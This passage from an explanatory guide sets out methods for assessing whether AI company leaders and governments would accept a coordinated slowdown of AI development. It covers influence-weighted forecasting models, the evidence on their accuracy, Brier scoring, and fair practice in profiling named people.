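The assessor records each actor's control, recognition of danger, willingness to cooperate and capacity to act in separate columns. Averaging an actor's scores would be a mistake, because an adviser who scored 100 for recognition and willingness but 0 for control and capacity would average 50, the same as someone who scored 50 on everything, even though the adviser couldn't delay anything.

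Multiplying probabilities works better. If there is a 60% chance that a chief executive would accept the delay, and a 70% chance that she could carry it out if she accepted it, the chance of both is 42%. This calculation leaves out whether she recognizes the danger, because a leader who dismisses the risk of extinction might accept a limit for other reasons. Recognition is still useful evidence of how she would react to new warning signs.

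The columns can overlap. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but competition stands in the way. Competition makes a leader less willing to slow down alone. An assessor who also lowered the leader's capacity rating for that reason would be counting competition twice.

Each judgement also needs a confidence level, which is different from a probability. We can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% estimate that Pichai would accept the delay would be little more than a guess. In the table below, "high" means that documents or repeated acts from independent sources agree. "Medium" means one good source or several weaker ones, and "low" means a remark or two, or an inference from someone else's behaviour. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence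 even for a guess.

| Actor | Control | Recognition | Willingness | Capacity | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, unless the board overrules him (medium) | Serious; 25% for a very bad outcome (high) | Probably yes (medium) | Cash for about a year's pause (medium) | Refusing terms that rivals had accepted |
| OpenAI | Altman, unless the board replaces him (medium) | Fears loss of control; no number (medium) | Leans yes; length unknown (low) | Has paused twice, briefly (medium) | The longest delay Altman would accept |
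| Alphabet | Pichai; Page and Brin can replace the board (high) | Pichai called the risk fairly high in 2025 (low) | Unknown for Pichai | Large income from other products (medium) | Pichai's own answer |
| Meta | Zuckerberg (high) | Doubted near-term danger in 2024 (medium) | Rejects a joint slowdown (medium) | Nobody inside can overrule him (high) | His answer once rivals had signed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk (medium) | Up to 20% for extinction (medium) | Yes in principle; no terms in 2026 (low) | Few internal checks (medium) | Terms he would sign |
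| DeepSeek | Liang; officials can overrule him (low) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A first-hand statement from Liang |
| Moonshot | Yang and the board; investors' rights unclear (low) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Its investment agreements; a statement from Yang |
| Alibaba | Wu and the board; officials can overrule them (low) | Wu speaks mostly of benefits (low) | Unknown | Unknown | Wu's view of a joint limit |
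| United States | Trump, through several departments (medium) | Dismisses extinction; accepts hacking danger (medium) | Narrow measures only (medium) | Doubtful legal power over training (medium) | Accepting a smaller American lead |
| China | Xi (medium) | Probably sees some risk; size unknown (low) | Offers talks; names no limit (low) | Could stop a company in practice (medium) | A published text on limits or inspection |
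| European Commission | Can't stop training in America or China (high) | Lists loss of control as a main risk (medium) | Supports global rules (medium) | Can restrict models within the EU (high) | Backing a limit that hurt a European company |

No entry for willingness is rated high confidence, because nobody has yet offered these leaders a verified joint delay. Even OpenAI's detailed proposals don't settle whether it would accept one. According to Huamani, OpenAI's ideal federal framework includes shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, but a company can support measuring progress without agreeing to slow it.

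Meta's row records a firm refusal from Zuckerberg, but with only medium confidence, because he doesn't appear to have said what he would do if OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies had all verifiably stopped. His control of Meta is much better established. That entry would change only if his voting power did, whereas one interview could change the entry for willingness.

### Weighting positions by influence

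The table doesn't predict what the actors would decide together. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita forecasts group decisions by weighting each actor's position by its influence and by how much it cares about the issue, which he calls salience. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) defines position as what an actor is currently asking for, which may differ from what it privately wants. Influence is an actor's potential to persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Salience is its willingness to attend to the issue when it comes up.

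The assessor must first decide what the ends of the scale mean. *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (2015), a guide to similar models, lists the range of plausible policy choices among the key data. In this invented case, 0 is no limit on AI development and 100 is the strictest limit under discussion. "Concern" means attention to the issue, so someone determined to block any limit would score high on concern.

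| Actor | Influence | Concern | Weight (influence × concern) | Support for a limit | Weight × support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 80 | 72.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60 | 24.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 10 | 4.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 90 | 18.0 |
| Total | | | 1.98 | | 118.8 |

The weighted mean is 118.8 ÷ 1.98 = 60. To find the weighted median, the assessor orders the actors from least to most support and adds their weights until the sum reaches half the total, 0.99. C and B together have 0.88, and adding A takes the sum past 0.99, so the median is A's position, 80.

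The two figures suit different ways of deciding. The mean is a rough guess at a compromise in which everyone gets something. The median is the position that would win a series of weighted majority votes if everyone preferred outcomes closer to their own. A and D would outvote B and C by 1.10 to 0.88 to reject any lower proposal, and A, B and C would outvote D to reject any higher one.

Neither figure predicts agreement if C has a veto. Suppose there is no limit today and C judges outcomes only by their distance from 10. C would then prefer having no limit to accepting anything above 20, and would block both 60 and 80. An assessor should therefore look for veto holders before calculating an average.

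She should also vary the inputs to see whether the answer changes. If A's concern were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the mean would fall only to about 55, but the median would drop from 80 to 60. Any value below 0.68 has the same effect on the median, and nobody can measure a leader's concern that precisely.

In Bueno de Mesquita's older full model, each actor decides whether to challenge each of the others, taking into account who would support it. A challenge may end in conflict, compromise or surrender. Positions then shift and another round begins. His newer model adds a score for resolve, from 0 for an actor who refuses any compromise to 100 for one who would accept any deal. Resolve could matter a lot between Anthropic and OpenAI, which both favour limits but disagree about what to limit.

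### Claims about accuracy

The most famous claim for the method's accuracy comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. He tested one of Bueno de Mesquita's models more than 1,200 times at the agency and found it accurate 90% of the time, according to *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011).

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the model had hit what Feder called the "bull's eye" in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts. But he concedes that the meaning of the 90% figure is less clear than he would like, because most of the reported assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

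Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert predictions, pointed out that a 90% record is unimpressive if the questions are easy, such as whether Phoenix will have dry weather. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita answered with a list of harder questions, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. That list answers the charge that the questions were easy, but Tetlock's other point, that simply averaging opinions also tends to beat individual experts, is more damaging.

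Christopher Achen found some support for it in European Union decisions. The weighted mean of governments' opening positions predicted the outcomes about as well as any of the complex models he compared, or better. Bueno de Mesquita's later tests on 162 EU issues, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, point the same way. These figures treat all governments as equally influential:

| Method | Average error | Median error |
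|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean of opening positions | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Older model | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Newer model | 22.8 | 12.7 |

The newer model did much better on the nine issues for which he had data on resolve, with a median error of 7.7 against 12.5 for the weighted mean, though that is too few issues to prove much. He also argues that models of coercion don't fit EU governments well, because those governments deal with one another constantly and trade favours. By that reasoning, his models should suit talks between Washington and Beijing better than regular safety meetings between American companies.

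Influence scores may matter less than they seem to. Giving some governments more influence than others in the model slightly increased the average error on the 162 issues. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010) compared models on 66 decisions. The best one was based on how much governments cared about the issue, and models based on power were less accurate on average.

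Outsiders have struggled to check the older model. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, found no complete description of it, so they pieced one together from his papers. Their version reproduced one of his published examples, a negotiation among ten European countries over when to apply emission standards to medium-sized cars, but its results on another example were very different from his. The results also changed considerably when they altered one arbitrary setting. In the car example, the predicted delay moved between 7.4 and 9.9 years over eight rounds without settling.

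Bueno de Mesquita's own published result for the cars was good, though. The model gave a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if talks ran slightly longer, and the countries agreed on 8.83. The weighted mean of their opening positions works out at 7.4. The full model can therefore be more accurate than the simple one, but not reliably enough for an assessor to trust it without comparing the two. He recommends using such results as one input among several, because the models assume that people are calculating and unemotional.

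### Testing an assessment with forecasts

An assessor can make an assessment testable by turning it into dated forecasts of acts that outsiders can observe, and by naming the source that will settle each forecast. One such forecast is "Meta will publicly name the outside auditor described in the White House Accord by 30 June 2027", whereas "Meta will take safety more seriously" is too vague to score.

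In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such forecasts. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an assessor makes four forecasts for June 2027, and only the first event happens. She compares herself with a no-change rule that gives every new event a 10% chance:

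| Event by 30 June 2027 | Her forecast | Invented outcome | Her score | No-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta names its auditor | 60% | Happens | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI announces another training pause | 30% | Doesn't happen | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Anthropic lengthens its 14-day wait | 20% | Doesn't happen | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The US and China agree to inspect each other's training | 5% | Doesn't happen | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
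| Average | | | 0.073 | 0.21 |

She beats the rule easily, but that result depends on one event. If Meta had not named its auditor, her average would have been 0.123 and the rule's only 0.01. She therefore needs dozens of forecasts before she can say much about her own skill.

A forecast of no change is often hard to beat. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie found that the best predictor of a country's type of government was the type it already had. Bueno de Mesquita accepted no change as a fair baseline for his own forecasts of how democratic each of about 100 countries would become. AI policy changes faster than systems of government, but a forecast of "no binding limit this quarter" would still have been right in every quarter of 2026 so far.

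A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. If the assessor expects Altman to pause because he fears losing control of AI, and he pauses because a data centre fails, her score improves even though the pause doesn't support her theory of him. She should write down her reason in advance and note afterwards whether it was correct.

### Where combined judgements go wrong

An assessor's table can become outdated when people change jobs. On 5 August, five weeks before Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he was leaving the post. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, and Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Hassabis may still have great influence, but an assessor who recorded his endorsement as the decision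 of the person running Google DeepMind would be wrong. Pichai said the reshuffle would accelerate Google's AI work, which is a small reason to doubt that he wanted to slow down at the time.

Opinions go out of date too. In January, Amodei predicted that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped or slowed down, and wrote, "I don’t see how we could possibly convince them to stop." By September he was proposing agreements with China, though he expected the most ambitious ones to be very hard to reach. A January assessment of his willingness to cooperate would have been too pessimistic by September.

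Counting one source twice makes weak evidence look strong. For example, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and Berkowitz repeated this for Axios. An assessor who found both articles would still have only Altman's word for his motive. A panel of assessors can make the same error. If three people each estimate 80% from different evidence, the right estimate may well be higher, because each has separate grounds. But there is no reason to go above 80% if all three read the same interview.

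Pichai's absence from the September endorsements might mean that he opposed the plan, that he was content to let Hassabis speak for Google, or that his lawyers advised him to say nothing. The assessor should record "no statement found" rather than guess his motive, and ask whether a person with his views would normally have spoken.

Leaders also learn what assessors reward, and might call a week of maintenance a safety pause. The assessor can keep some forecasts sealed until their deadline so that nobody can stage actions to match them. To prove later that she hasn't altered a sealed file, she can publish its hash now, a short code that would change if anyone changed a word of the file.

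### Assessing named people fairly

People who can impose a risk on everyone else should expect scrutiny of how they decide whether to do so. The case for scrutiny is weaker for people with less power. Zuckerberg's votes, public statements and company policies are fair subjects. A junior researcher who signed a petition has little power over a training run and could lose her job if a profile drew attention to her, so an assessor should usually count such people without naming them.

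The assessor should collect only what bears on the decision, even about a powerful person. A chief executive's marriage or religion rarely does. Health is a harder case because a serious illness could soon put someone else in charge, but a published succession plan usually shows who would take over, without the need for medical records. The assessor can use private emails released by a court, but not stolen ones, because using them would reward the thief and they might be forged. European data protection law covers even public facts about named people and gives extra protection to their political opinions, with exceptions for journalism and research.

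Assessors should avoid diagnosing personalities from a distance. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* published psychiatrists' opinions that Barry Goldwater, then running for US president, was mentally unfit for the office. He sued and won. The American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they had not examined. Instead of calling Altman a narcissist, an assessor can point out that he left extinction out of his 2024 essay, which readers can check.

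Before publishing, the assessor should send each person their entry, allow perhaps two weeks for a reply and print any answer beside the judgement. She should correct factual errors but not let the person veto her conclusions. She should apply the same deadline and standard of evidence to leaders whether they support or reject a slowdown. She shouldn't treat a failure to reply as an admission, especially from someone in China who may not be free to answer.

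A good profile records what evidence would change a leader's mind, so it can help other people persuade that leader. This is legitimate if the evidence is true and the persuader would be willing to explain the approach to the leader directly. Voters, shareholders and journalists can also use a profile to apply open pressure. A profile could also help a blackmailer or a foreign spy, so the assessor should leave out home addresses, travel plans and personal weaknesses.

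An assessor's mistakes can do harm even when everyone means well. In the game described earlier, a chief executive slows down only if she thinks her rival is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. If an assessor published 60% when the true figure was 75%, and the chief executive believed it, she would race. An assessor who publishes an estimate of someone's willingness should therefore show the range and the evidence behind it, so that rivals don't treat a guess as a reason to give up on cooperation.
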